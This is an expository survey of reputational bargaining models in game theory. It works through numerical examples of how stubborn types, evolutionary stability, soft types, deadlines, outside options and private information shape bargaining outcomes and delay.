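People may be stubborn without having a reason. If stubborn people do well, others may copy them or inherit their habits. Abreu and Sethi study a large population whose members bargain in random pairs. Everyone has the same preferences over agreements, but the model deducts a small amount from rational players' payoffs because their behaviour is more sophisticated.

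A mix of types is stable in their sense if it meets two conditions, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarise. First, all the types present must earn the same on average. Second, if a few players of another type arrive, the existing types must earn more than the new population average, so that the newcomers die out.

A population of purely rational players is unstable if rationality has any cost, however small, because stubborn players lose even less by never conceding when they are rare enough. If everyone demands 0.6 and a fraction z of the population is stubborn, a stubborn player's loss is 0.4 × z^1.5, by the formula from the previous section. Suppose rationality costs 0.001. The first few stubborn players lose almost nothing and save 0.001, so their numbers grow. As they become more common, they meet each other more often and reach deadlock, which increases their loss. Their share stops growing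 at about 1.8 per cent, where the loss equals the 0.001 saved. If rationality costs only a tenth as much, it stops at about 0.4 per cent.

This calculation covers only one demand, but a stable population must also resist newcomers who demand something else. Abreu and Sethi prove that if some stubborn players in such a population demand a share a, others must demand 1 − a. Suppose some demand 0.6 and nobody demands 0.4. A newcomer who demands 0.61 can agree with the same stubborn players as someone who demands 0.6, and may get slightly more. But if 5 per cent of the population demands 0.4, the newcomer can never agree with them. She loses 0.6 in one meeting out of twenty, or 0.03 on average, and gains at most 0.01 in each of the others. Experimenters who ran Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory found signs of such complementary demands.

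Fanning and Wolitzky report that for any a above one half, there is a stable population in which stubborn players demand only a or 1 − a. It also contains rational players if the payoff penalty for being rational is small enough. A simpler population without rational players shows how the two demands can coexist. Two players who both demand 0.6 never agree. A player who demands 0.6 and one who demands 0.4 each get what they ask for, and two who demand 0.4 divide the surplus equally. Both types earn 0.48 when one player in five demands 0.6. If more did, they would meet each other too often and earn less than the players who demand 0.4. For other demands, the shares at which both types earn the same are as follows.

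| Larger demand | Smaller demand | Fraction making the larger demand | Average payoff | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.495 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.48 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.18 | 64% |

A rational player who joined the population of players demanding 0.6 or 0.4 could demand 0.6 and give in whenever her opponent also demanded 0.6. She would earn 0.56 instead of 0.48, so rational players would spread unless being rational reduced their payoff by more than 0.08.

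In Abreu and Sethi's full model, stable populations similarly range from those in which everyone agrees immediately to those that waste the whole surplus. The fraction of behavioural types is greatest when players waste almost none or almost all of the surplus.

Evolution can therefore explain why a population contains stubborn players, and it rules out some mixtures, such as one where they all demand 0.6. It doesn't explain why a society settles on 0.6 and 0.4 rather than 0.9 and 0.1. It also may not produce the rich set of types that Abreu and Gul use to reach the Rubinstein split, since a stable population can have only two demands.

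The argument assumes that working out when to give in takes more effort than following a fixed plan, which is plausible. It also assumes that people stay stubborn in every negotiation, even when their opponent has obviously stopped listening, which is less plausible. Someone who could learn with little effort to give up after 20 years would do better than someone who never gives up, so a theory of evolved stubbornness has to explain why nobody learns this.

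### Delegates and political promises

Many negotiators hold firm because somebody else won't let them give way. A delegate whose instructions forbid her to accept less than 0.6 is literally a behavioural type while those instructions stand, even if she and her employer are both perfectly rational.

Which model fits a delegate depends on how the employer chose the figure. A company that forbids its sales staff to give any customer a discount didn't choose its price to influence a particular buyer, so Abreu and Gul's fixed types describe its staff well. An employer who picks a figure for one negotiation, without knowing whether she will be able to change it later, is closer to the players in Kambe's model, who get stuck by chance after making their demands. If she knows from the start that she can't change the figure, and chooses it with the other side's reaction in mind, she is in the position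 of Sanktjohanser's stubborn players. A delegate who can phone for new instructions isn't committed, though she may pretend to be.

Political costs also fit different models, depending on how they grow. Basak's model applies if a leader loses nothing until she gives up more than a certain amount, and then loses her seat. Dutta's model is a better fit if each further concession costs her more. Dutta's model has no stubborn types. A player can commit herself because backing down is costly, and how firmly she can commit depends on both sides' demands. Dutta finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. In the equilibria with delay, the players lower their demands gradually. Abreu and Gul's bargainers can't do this, because lowering a demand amounts to conceding in their model.

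## Does the result depend on which stubborn types are assumed?

Stubbornness takes different forms in a delegate with fixed instructions, a leader who picked her own red line and a population split between demands of 0.6 and 0.4. If the outcome of bargaining depends on the form, an economist who doesn't know which forms exist can't predict the outcome.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that this worry applies to repeated games more generally. The "folk theorem" says that sufficiently patient players in an infinitely repeated game can sustain any average payoffs that leave each player better off than the worst the others could inflict on her. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a long but finite game allows nearly the same payoffs if players might be irrational. The probability of irrationality can be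 arbitrarily small, as long as the modeller can choose the form it takes.

Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Each player has a 1 per cent chance of being a type who follows a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice, and then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. If anyone breaks the cycle, this type defects for ever. Over a cycle, player 1 averages 1.17 a round and player 2 averages 0.5.

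A rational player who breaks the cycle reveals that she is rational, and both players then defect until the end, so she gains at most 1.5 by breaking it. If player 2 keeps to the cycle with n rounds left, the 1 per cent chance that her opponent will do the same is worth about 0.005n to her, but she risks losing about 0.5 if her opponent breaks it first. She therefore keeps to the cycle while more than about 400 rounds remain, and player 1 has even more reason to. In a game of 10,000 rounds, both follow it for at least the first 9,600. A type whose cycle favoured player 2 would reverse their payoffs.

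Types as simple as this one can support any payoffs that give both players more than an equilibrium of the one-round game does. For the remaining payoffs, Fudenberg and Maskin use types who punish a departure for a fixed number of rounds. They suggest that economists could still argue for or against an equilibrium based on the irrationality it requires.

### When one right type is enough

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved that the list of types matters much less when one very patient player meets a series of short-lived opponents. She gets at least about as much as she could by publicly committing to her best plan. This holds whatever other types her opponents think possible, provided they assign some probability to a type that always follows that plan.

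The chain store example shows why. Suppose each possible competitor stays out if he thinks a fight is more likely than not. The store has a 0.01 probability of being a type that always fights, but it could also be one of many other types, such as one that fights ten times and then stops. A rational store that fights everyone who enters will have to fight at most six times. A competitor who enters thinks the chance of a fight is one half or less, so by Bayes' rule a fight at least doubles the probability that the store is the type that always fights. Six doublings take this probability from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1. The other types can affect when these fights happen, but a very patient store loses little from six fights.

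The bound carries over to bargaining only in part, because a bargainer faces a single opponent who also looks ahead. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, explain that in a repeated game such an opponent may not respond to a firm plan as the player hopes, because she may fear that the player is a vindictive type who will turn on her later. In bargaining, she has no such fear when she accepts an offer, because accepting ends the game. But she can still refuse for a long time, and the delay hurts both sides.

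Counting surprises still limits how long she can refuse. In the proof of Myerson's result, where player 1 demanded 0.6, that count alone allowed a delay of up to 260 years. The rest of the proof relied on player 1 not settling for less when her opponent is about to give in. A rational player 1 and a type who never accepts less than 0.6 both behave this way, but a modeller could imagine types who don't.

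Abreu and Gul's guarantee has the same form as Fudenberg and Levine's. When stubborn types are rare, one type that demands a player's Rubinstein share is enough to secure that share for her, whatever other types are assumed. But in Abreu and Gul's model, the share each type demands is also the least it will accept.

Suppose instead that player 1 might be a type who demands 0.7 but would accept four fifths of that, or 0.56. Player 2 is certainly rational, and both are equally patient. Player 2 now has no reason to concede 0.7, because she can offer 0.56 and conclude that player 1 is rational if he refuses. With frequent alternating offers, they would then split the surplus equally, leaving player 1 with 0.5, so a rational player 1 accepts 0.56 too. The reduction of bargaining to a concession game relied on a new offer being nearly equivalent to conceding, and that no longer holds.

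Suppose some of the people who demand 0.7 would accept 0.56 and others never would. Player 2 loses almost nothing by finding out which kind an opponent is if the flexible ones accept promptly, but loses much more if they take years to give in.

Even with Abreu and Gul's simple types, the prediction depends on the list of stubborn types when the right type is missing. Sanktjohanser gives the example of two equally patient players whose types demand 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5. Demanding 3/5 is at least as good as demanding 2/5, whether the opponent demands 2/5 or 3/5. Rational players therefore demand 3/5, tie in the race between reputations and expect only 2/5 each. A modeller can produce any payoff up to one half by choosing which types to include.

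### Stubborn players who choose their demands

With fixed types, the fraction of stubborn players who make each demand never changes. In Sanktjohanser's model, that fraction depends on the equilibrium, and so does the reputation a player gains from each demand. In the earlier example, each player is stubborn with probability 0.1, and both types randomize between 1/3 and 4/5. Sanktjohanser's equations give these values for that example.

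| Demand | How often a rational player makes it | How often a stubborn player makes it | Reputation it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 4/5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The greedy demand brings twice as much reputation as the modest one, which makes up for some of the disadvantage of being greedy. A player who makes the unexpected demand of one half gets no reputation.

This punishment has to be severe. If opponents thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that someone who demanded half was stubborn, a rational player would expect 0.385 from demanding half, compared with 0.371 in equilibrium. If they kept their original estimate of 10 per cent, she would expect 0.47. Sanktjohanser reported in slides from 2017 that if players never revise their beliefs after an unexpected demand, everyone demands half in the only remaining equilibrium. The many equilibria therefore depend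 on opponents being almost certain that a person who makes a moderate but unexpected demand is flexible.

Rational and stubborn players can both be indifferent between the same two demands. In many signalling models this is impossible, because one type always loses relatively less by sending the stronger signal. Here the loss from being unable to concede doesn't steadily rise or fall as the demand increases. A stubborn player who demands 1/3 loses nothing by her stubbornness against opponents who demand 1/3, and about 0.014 against those who demand 4/5. If she demands 4/5, she loses about 0.024 against opponents who demand 1/3 and almost nothing against those who demand 4/5, because the moment when she would want to concede is so far away. About 63 per cent of opponents demand 4/5, so her average loss is 0.009 with either demand.

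As stubbornness becomes very rare, the equilibrium gets simpler. A player who demands 4/5 almost always concedes at once to one who demands 1/3. If both demand 4/5, they tie and each expects 1/5. If both demand 1/3, the model's rule for dividing the remainder gives each of them half on average. Let p be the probability that an opponent demands 4/5. A rational player is indifferent when

(1 − p)/2 + p/3 = 2(1 − p)/3 + p/5,

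which gives p = 5/9 and an expected payoff of about 0.41. More generally, for a smaller demand a₁ of at most one half and a larger demand a₂ incompatible with it, each rational player expects

1/2 − (1/2 − a₁)²/(a₂ − 1/2).

| Smaller demand | Larger demand | Probability of the larger demand | Each player's payoff | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.475 | 5% |
| 0.33 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.41 | 19% |
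| 0.20 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.275 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 61% | 0.316 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 98% | 0.06 | 88% |

Raising the larger demand from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the players better off. A deadlock between two players who both make the larger demand becomes more wasteful, but players make that demand less often.

All the loss comes from negotiations in which both players make the larger demand. With demands of 1/3 and 4/5, this happens in 31 per cent of negotiations, and half of those last more than ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. In each of these equilibria the two players have equal expected payoffs, so the equilibria differ in how much the players lose to delay, not in who expects more.

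The division can vary only if the two players behave differently. In one equilibrium, player 1 demands 0.9, player 2 demands 0.1 and they agree at once. Any other two demands that add up to 1 also have such an equilibrium. Player 2 doesn't ask for more because player 1 would then assume that she is rational and hold out. These equilibria also exist when the players announce their demands one after the other, although mixtures like the one between 1/3 and 4/5 don't. If the players can use a public lottery to choose among equilibria, they can reach every feasible pair of payoffs, including pairs that combine an unequal division with delay. Sanktjohanser leaves open whether they can do so without a lottery.

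### Why D1 doesn't restore the prediction

A theorist might try to rule out the harsh beliefs that support these equilibria with D1, a standard refinement that compares how strongly each type is tempted to make an unexpected move. Suppose one type would gain from the move under every response that would leave the other type at least as well off, and under some further responses too. Opponents must then attribute the move to the first type.

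This has no effect in the equilibrium with demands of 0.9 and 0.1. A rational player 2 loses nothing by asking for more than 0.1, because she can still concede and take 0.1 whatever player 1 believes, whereas a stubborn player 2 may get nothing. Any belief of player 1's that would make the higher demand attractive to a stubborn player 2 would also make it attractive to a rational one, so D1 allows him to keep assuming that she is rational.

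D1 eliminates some of the symmetric equilibria. In the example with demands of 1/3 and 4/5, a stubborn player would gain from demanding half if opponents believed there was at least about a 0.7 per cent chance that she was stubborn, while a rational player would need about 0.8 per cent. Under D1, opponents must then treat a demand for half as a sign of stubbornness, and the equilibrium breaks down. This fits a result in the 2017 slides that, among symmetric equilibria where both types choose from the same one or two demands, D1 leaves only the one in which everyone demands half.

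But the 2022 version of *Optimally Stubborn* shows more broadly that, for any payoff between 0 and 1/2, if stubbornness is rare enough, some symmetric equilibrium satisfies D1 and gives rational players that payoff. Sanktjohanser's publication page at Toulouse still listed it only as a working paper in December 2025.

The model does restrict behaviour. In the limit, at most one of the demands that rational players make in a symmetric equilibrium is below one half. Either they all make the same demand of at least one half, or they make one smaller demand and one or more larger ones that are incompatible with it. If rational and stubborn players make the same set of demands, that set contains at most two. If stubborn players make a demand that rational players do not, it is the smallest demand anyone makes.

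With fixed types, by contrast, rational players imitate every demand on the list that exceeds some threshold. An experimenter could in principle tell the two models apart by looking at opening demands, without knowing how common stubbornness is.

### Plans that change over time

Abreu and Gul's types never change their demands, but a real negotiator might withdraw an offer after a deadline or reward a concession with one of her own. Abreu and Pearce allow a finite list of such plans. They also let players affect each other's payoffs during the negotiation, as two countries do when they keep tariffs in place until they sign a trade agreement. The players can at any time sign a binding contract that settles everything from then on.

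Without behavioural types, every efficient division that gives each player at least what she can secure on her own can arise in equilibrium in this game. Abreu and Pearce find that with these types and equally patient players, payoffs approach a single pair as the probability of stubbornness goes to zero. That pair is the solution in John Nash's 1953 theory of *bargaining with threats*, where each player first chooses how she will behave if there is no agreement. The players then choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. If they can transfer payoffs one for one, both gain equally.

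Suppose two countries can share 10 a year under a treaty. Until they sign, each gets 3 a year if both behave mildly. If country 1 is harsh, it loses 1 and country 2 loses 3. If country 2 is harsh, it loses 2 and country 1 loses 1. Country 1 should threaten to be harsh, since this hurts country 2 more than itself, and country 2 should be mild, since being harsh would hurt itself more. Without a treaty, country 1 would then get 2 and country 2 would get 0. The treaty adds 8 to their combined payoff, and splitting this equally gives country 1 a total of 6 and country 2 a total of 4.

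The race between reputations leads to the same numbers. Suppose country 1 demands 6 and is harsh while it waits, and country 2 demands 5 and is mild. Country 2 could have 4 a year by conceding, gets 0 while it waits and would gain 1 if country 1 gave in first. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, country 1 must concede at a rate of 0.1 × 4/1 = 0.4 a year to keep country 2 indifferent. The same calculation gives country 2 a rate of 0.1 × (5 − 2)/1 = 0.3. Country 1's reputation grows faster, so when stubbornness is very rare country 2 almost always concedes at once. If country 1 were mild, the rates would be 0.1 for country 1 and 0.2 for country 2, and country 1 would concede. Being harsh helps country 1 because it makes waiting worse for country 2.

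Suppose country 2 tries to do better by varying its offer to country 1, which starts at 4, falls to 3.5 for some years and then returns to 4. Country 1 will let the first offer of 4 lapse only if country 2 concedes with probability at least P when the offer falls, where 4 = 6P + 3.5(1 − P). This gives P = 0.2.

In the last 2.9 years before the offer improves again, country 1 never concedes, because it would rather wait for 4 than accept 3.5. Country 2 will wait through this period only if country 1 concedes with probability two thirds at the end of it. The manoeuvre helps country 1. If neither country concedes at these two moments, country 2's reputation grows by a quarter at the first, and country 1's triples at the second, when the period ends.

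Abreu and Pearce prove that a player who always makes Nash's demand and carries out Nash's threat gets almost her Nash payoff against any plan on the list, when stubbornness is rare enough and about equally rare on both sides. She gains almost nothing by imitating a more complicated type. Abreu and Pearce assume that each side has a type who follows Nash's advice, though they note that a rich set of types would do nearly as well.

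They also assume that the types are *transparent*, meaning that each behavioural player truthfully announces her whole plan at the start. A rational player can make the same announcement. After hearing a plan, the opponent therefore knows that the player is either the behavioural type committed to that plan or rational.

### The tough and the merely tough-looking

In *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, Wolitzky (2011) drops the truthful announcements. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 a year if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Each player may be a hard type who always defects, demands a contract worth 1 a year and never accepts less. If this is the only behavioural type and it has any positive probability, rational players get exactly 1 each in every equilibrium.

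Now suppose that nine in ten behavioural players are soft. Soft players also defect and demand 1, but at a random moment they give in and accept the current offer, provided it is non-negative. For simplicity, Wolitzky lets rational players prove at the outset that they are rational. If rational players are expected to do so, a player who doesn't must be hard or soft, and at first she is probably soft.

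Her opponent could accept 1 immediately, or he could demand 2, the most he could get from a soft player, and wait. Wolitzky chooses the rate at which soft players give in so that, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, the opponent sees a 10 per cent chance of success each year. By waiting a year he loses about 0.1 in interest but gains a one-in-ten chance of an extra 1, so he is willing to wait until all the soft players would have given in. This takes ln(10)/0.1, or 23 years.

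A rational player who imitates the hard type therefore gets 1 only after 23 years, which is worth 0.1 at the start. She would rather prove that she is rational and accept any agreement that gives her more than 0.1. The same is true of her opponent, so two rational players can divide the 2 available in any way that gives each more than 0.1. This argument depends only on the ratio of soft to hard types, so the total probability of behavioural types can be tiny.

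Making both players more patient doesn't help. If both discount at 1 per cent a year, the opponent will wait even if soft players give in only a tenth as fast. He then holds out for 230 years, and the delayed payoff is again worth 0.1. In Fudenberg and Levine's setting, by contrast, the six fights matter less to a more patient store, and its short-lived opponents behave as before.

Wolitzky proves the result for any finite game and any initial list of types. Moving part of each type's probability to a soft counterpart is enough to make almost every efficient division that gives both players more than they could secure alone an equilibrium outcome. The amount that must be moved doesn't depend on the list and doesn't grow as the players become more patient. A researcher who assumes only that certain types have positive probability therefore can't rule out any of these divisions.

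The soft types have to be common relative to the hard ones. If only one behavioural player in five is soft, the construction in the example supports only payoffs between 0.8 and 1.2. Wolitzky stresses that Abreu and Pearce's prediction still holds when a small share of the behavioural types are soft, but does not establish how large that share can be before the prediction fails.

A similar device would overturn Myerson's result for the division of a surplus of 1. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6, player 2 is certainly rational and both discount at 10 per cent a year. Player 2 can accept 0.4 now or wait, and he gets nearly everything if player 1 turns out to be soft and gives in. He is willing to wait if this happens at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.067 a year. If player 1 is nine times as likely to be soft as hard, player 2 can hold out for about 35 years. A rational player 1 who imitated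 the hard type would then expect a payoff of only about 0.02.

She does better by revealing that she is rational, because frequent alternating offers would then give her half. The outcome in this case would still be a single division, but the soft types would make it depend again on who may make offers and when, which would remove the theory's main advantage over Rubinstein's.

### What the list of types has to contain

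The prediction holds only if some people on each side would insist on a particular share, whatever others concluded from it. For equally patient players that share is one half, and some people would plausibly insist on it out of fairness. Including such people also restores the equal split in Sanktjohanser's model when rational and stubborn players make the same demands.

If one player is twice as patient as the other, the right demand for her is two thirds, but no familiar norm tells people to insist on exactly that share. A type who follows Nash's advice is stranger still, since she must work out the best threat in a particular game and then stick to it whatever the consequences. Anyone defending these types has to assume a set rich enough to include nearly every demand, and therefore the right one.

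Opponents must also be able to tell who is tough, or at least have no strong reason to think that most tough-looking players are soft. Wolitzky observes that other reputation results for equally patient players, including some outside bargaining, depend on similar restrictions. Some allow only one behavioural type, while others require the remaining types to reveal themselves at a steady rate or to become vanishingly rare.

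Under these conditions, rational players get nearly the same payoffs in the limit even if a modeller changes many other details, for example by adding greedy types, changing how common the various stubborn types are by any fixed factor, or letting plans vary over time.

I find the condition on soft types the hardest to accept as a general assumption. Most people have met negotiators who called an offer final and later took less, but far fewer have met one who would refuse a good deal forever. If tough-looking negotiators are usually soft types, Wolitzky's mixture is closer to ordinary experience than a list of purely hard types. The standard list fits better where the other side can check the commitment, as when a company publishes a rule against discounts and customers can see that nobody has received one.

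## Does the result survive deadlines, private preferences and the chance to leave?

Abreu and Gul's players can bargain only with each other, whereas a customer who faces a company with a published rule against discounts can usually buy from someone else. The players also face no deadline, know each other's discount rates and can't take their dispute to court. Later models keep the stubborn types but change these assumptions.

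### When leaving beats giving in

An *outside option* is what a player gets by ending the negotiation. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that outside options can cancel the effect of stubborn types when a player does better by leaving than by accepting a stubborn opponent's demand. The game then has a unique perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each rational player reveals her rationality as soon as possible.

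Suppose two equally patient players each have a 1 per cent chance of being a stubborn type who demands 0.7, and each can leave at any time and get 0.35. If they couldn't leave, rational players would imitate the stubborn type, build their reputations equally fast and expect only 0.3 each. Because they can get 0.35 by leaving, nobody accepts 0.3, so imitating the stubborn type can't win 0.7.

If rational players always reveal themselves, anyone who insists on 0.7 must be stubborn, so her opponent leaves and she gets only her outside option of 0.35. A player who reveals that she is rational gets 0.5 from a rational opponent and 0.35 otherwise, or 0.4985 on average. The outside options raise her payoff from 0.3 to almost 0.5, although players hardly ever use them. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when the outside options may become available only later, or when only one player has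 one.

The players avoid the waste, but the bargaining protocol matters again, because once both have revealed that they are rational, they play an ordinary bargaining game. If player 1 could make two offers for each one of player 2's, she would get 0.65 instead of half, and she would get more if player 2 could not leave.

A defender can reply that this argument works only against greedy types. A type who demands 0.6 leaves her opponent 0.4, which is better than the outside option of 0.35, so a rational player can profitably imitate her and the concession game returns. With a rich set of types, equally patient players end up near an equal split as stubbornness becomes rare. The outside options then remove only demands above 0.65, which would have lost to a more moderate demand anyway. Compte and Jehiel's result therefore matters most when the only stubborn types are very greedy or when the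 outside options are very good.

The value of leaving may also depend on how other people bargain. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) describes a 2014 model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which many buyers and sellers search for partners, so a player who leaves has to find a new one. Bargaining in that model can be inefficient even when stubborn players are very rare.

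The example suggests why a market offers less protection than a fixed outside option. If every new partner would also demand 0.7, a player who left would get about 0.3 after a search, which is worth less than 0.3 now. Giving in would then be better than leaving, so imitating the stubborn type would be worthwhile after all.

### Deadlines

Suppose a deal becomes worthless at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment of a known final day. Both players demand 0.6, and they lose nothing by waiting until that day. Let h be the probability per hour that the deadline arrives, given that it hasn't yet. A player who waits risks losing the 0.4 she could get by conceding, but gains 0.2 if her opponent concedes first. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding if her opponent concedes at a rate of 0.4h/0.2 = 2h.

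As the day goes on, h rises, so agreements become more frequent. A negotiation still going with six hours left is four times as likely to end in agreement in the next minute as one at the start of the day. With priors of 0.01, every rational player has conceded at least 2.4 hours before the last possible moment. But about a fifth of negotiations miss the deadline, so players lose as much of the surplus as they do to delay in the original game.

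Jack Fanning analysed deadlines of this kind in 2016. He found that with stationary types, who never change their demands, outcomes approach Nash's solution as stubborn types become rare. Here that means half each, even if one player is more patient. When stubborn types are very rare, reputations must grow enormously, and most of this growth can happen only in the last moments, when h is extremely high. Both players then fear losing the deal far more than they mind ordinary delay, so their discount rates hardly matter and the player who demands more gives in.

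Fanning found a different split when types can change their demands over time. It matches the outcome of a game of alternating offers with the same deadline. Suppose player 1 discounts at 5 per cent and player 2 at 10 per cent, and the deadline is ten years away. Player 1 might start with a demand x above one half and lower it by d a year. Player 2 then loses interest on 1 − x by waiting, but her opponent's offer improves. If player 2's offer to player 1 worsens at the same rate, waiting is equally costly for both when

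r₂(1 − x) − d = r₁x + d, which gives d = (r₂(1 − x) − r₁x)/2.

If x must reach one half at the deadline, it starts at about 0.59 when the deadline is ten years away and 0.65 when it is thirty years away. With a very distant deadline, it starts near two thirds, the Rubinstein split. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, credit an early version of Fanning's paper with finding the changing plan that rational players should almost always imitate.

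A patient player gains from the time before the deadline only if some stubborn players would lower their demands as it approaches. This is awkward for the theory because, in the baseline model, a player who lowers her demand reveals that she is rational.

### Waiting for news

Fanning showed in 2018 that uncertainty about future costs can cause delay that persists however rare stubborn types become. For example, suppose both players discount at an annual rate of 10 per cent for the first year. At the end of that year, both learn which of them will discount at 90 per cent from then on, while the other stays at 10 per cent. Each is equally likely to become the impatient one. Each side's stubborn types demand either 0.5 or 0.9.

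When player 1 demands 0.5, player 2 can do better than an immediate equal split by demanding 0.9. If player 2 is the patient one, she wins the race and gets 0.9. If she is impatient, she concedes and still gets half. Her average is 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting for the year. Player 1 gets only 0.27, so she would rather demand 0.9 as well.

In the limit, both players almost always demand 0.9, wait a year for the news and then settle at once on the patient player's terms. Each expects 0.45, so they lose about a tenth of the surplus. Making stubbornness rarer doesn't shorten the wait, because they are waiting for the news and not to learn who is stubborn.

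The delay would disappear if some stubborn people had more flexible plans. Suppose player 1 might be a type who demands half now, and after the news demands 0.9 if she is patient or 0.1 if she isn't. If player 2 refused, he could expect only half, a year later, so he would accept half immediately. As with deadlines, the result depends on whether stubborn people adjust to circumstances that matter to everyone else.

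### An opponent whose patience is unknown

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti study a player A who doesn't know the discount rate of her opponent B. Suppose A discounts at 10 per cent a year, and B is equally likely to discount at 100 per cent (impatient) or 1 per cent (patient). If A knew B's rate, the Rubinstein split would give her 0.91 against the impatient B and 0.09 against the patient one.

Their first theorem uses stationary types. As stubbornness becomes rare, the players agree almost at once, and A gets what she would get if B were certain to be patient, which is 0.09 in this example. This holds even if B is 90 per cent likely to be impatient.

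The reason is again that reputations take a long time to build. If B concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year and nine Bs in ten are impatient, the impatient ones will all have conceded after about 23 years. As stubbornness becomes rarer, this time stays the same but the whole contest gets longer, lasting up to 138 years with a prior of 1 in a million and 276 years with 1 in 10¹². A would therefore spend most of a long contest against a patient opponent, and this prospect determines what she gets at the start.

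Abreu and colleagues then make one change, adding stubborn types of B who wait a while before making their first demand. In the earlier version, a B who stayed silent revealed that he was rational, but now he can stay silent without losing his reputation for stubbornness.

In the example, A now demands about 0.91. The patient B waits about 2.4 years and then demands 0.99, which A almost always accepts. The impatient B could do the same, but at his discount rate, 0.99 after that wait is worth only 0.09 now, the same as he gets by accepting A's demand immediately. He almost always accepts immediately. By Abreu and colleagues' formulas, A expects about 0.46, five times as much as before, and half of the negotiations last more than two years.

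The two kinds of B can't separate completely. If A believed that only an impatient B would speak shortly before the 2.4 years were up, the patient B would speak then too, because A would expect a short contest and concede faster than is needed to make a patient B hold out. A few impatient Bs must therefore delay speaking as well, so that A remains unsure whom she faces.

A doesn't always try to separate the patient B from the impatient one. Suppose B has only a 30 per cent chance of being impatient, and the impatient B discounts at 3.3 per cent instead of 100. A then asks for only 0.09 and gets it immediately, because a higher demand would too often mean a long wait. The model still predicts a single set of payoffs in the limit, but they now depend on how likely B is to be patient.

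The assumption that overturns the earlier result, that some people wait before naming a price, is hard to dismiss. Such people are no stranger than those who name a price at once and never change it. A model that leaves them out produces immediate agreement partly because its players cannot safely stay silent.

### A seller whose cost is unknown

Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, find delay with stationary types when the buyer doesn't know the seller's production cost. The buyer values the good at 1 and names a price first. The seller either accepts or names a higher price, which starts the usual waiting game. Both discount at the same rate.

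Suppose the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.7. The Rubinstein split would give a price of 0.6 with a low-cost seller and 0.85 with a high-cost one. The buyer can offer 0.85, which both sellers accept, and keep 0.15. Or she can offer 0.6, which only the low-cost seller accepts. The high-cost seller would lose money at 0.6, so he never concedes, and he demands the entire value of 1. The buyer eventually pays it and keeps nothing.

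The buyer does better by offering 0.6 if the chance that the seller has a low cost is above 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The high-cost seller then has to wait before he is paid, because otherwise the low-cost seller would also demand 1. The low-cost seller makes 0.4 by accepting 0.6 and would make 0.8 at a price of 1, so the delay has to halve the value of a deal. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a fixed delay would have to last about seven years.

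They prove in their first theorem that this delay persists as stubbornness becomes rare if the two costs are far enough apart and the low cost is likely enough. If the costs were 0.2 and 0.4, the buyer would offer 0.7 and both sellers would accept at once.

The theorem also assumes that some stubborn sellers demand the whole value of the good. A buyer who gets nothing by conceding doesn't care when she concedes, so she can wait a long time before doing it. Pei and Vairo contrast this with a 2023 paper in which Fanning excludes such sellers, allows many closely spaced valuations and finds no delay. The disagreement is partly about whether any seller would insist on the full value.

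In their second theorem the seller chooses his cost. Suppose he can lower it from 0.7 to 0.2 by secretly buying a machine for 0.3. The machine saves more than it costs, but if the buyer were sure he had it, she would offer 0.6 and take much of the benefit. In every equilibrium he buys it with probability close to 0.375, which makes the buyer indifferent between her two offers.

A better machine can make this worse. If it lowered the cost to 0.15 for the same price, he would buy it with a probability of only about 0.35. In this example, the opportunity to buy the machine adds nothing to total welfare, because the machine's price and the delays use up the whole gain.

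Pei and Vairo suggest this may help explain why some farmers don't plant pest-resistant cotton. In one sample from Pakistan's Punjab, only 62 per cent of large landholders had adopted it. Pei and Vairo acknowledge other explanations, such as poor access to credit, and the adoption figure is consistent with those as well as their own.

*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) considers a buyer who privately knows both his value for a good and his outside option. When the sets of values and types are rich and stubbornness is very rare, the buyer either buys or leaves immediately. The seller's price is below the lowest possible outside option or half the lowest possible value, whichever is larger.

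If the lowest value is 0.6 and the lowest outside option is 0.1, the price is below 0.3. At a price of 0.29, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and an outside option of 0.4 would leave, although the good is worth more to him than the alternative. There is no delay, but some worthwhile trades don't happen.

### The right to go to court

Ekmekci and Zhang let one or both players threaten to settle the dispute through a court, an arbitrator or a war. In their model, a stubborn player has a justified claim. A justified player 1 finds the evidence he needs at random, at a rate of γ a year, and then issues an ultimatum. A rational player 1 has no evidence but can bluff by issuing an ultimatum at any time. His opponent can give in or pay to have the case decided, and the court favours a justified player over an unjustified one.

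If only player 1 can sue, the equilibrium is unique and both players concede at the same rates as before. Player 1 bluffs more and more often, then stops once his opponent looks so likely to be justified that bluffing no longer benefits him.

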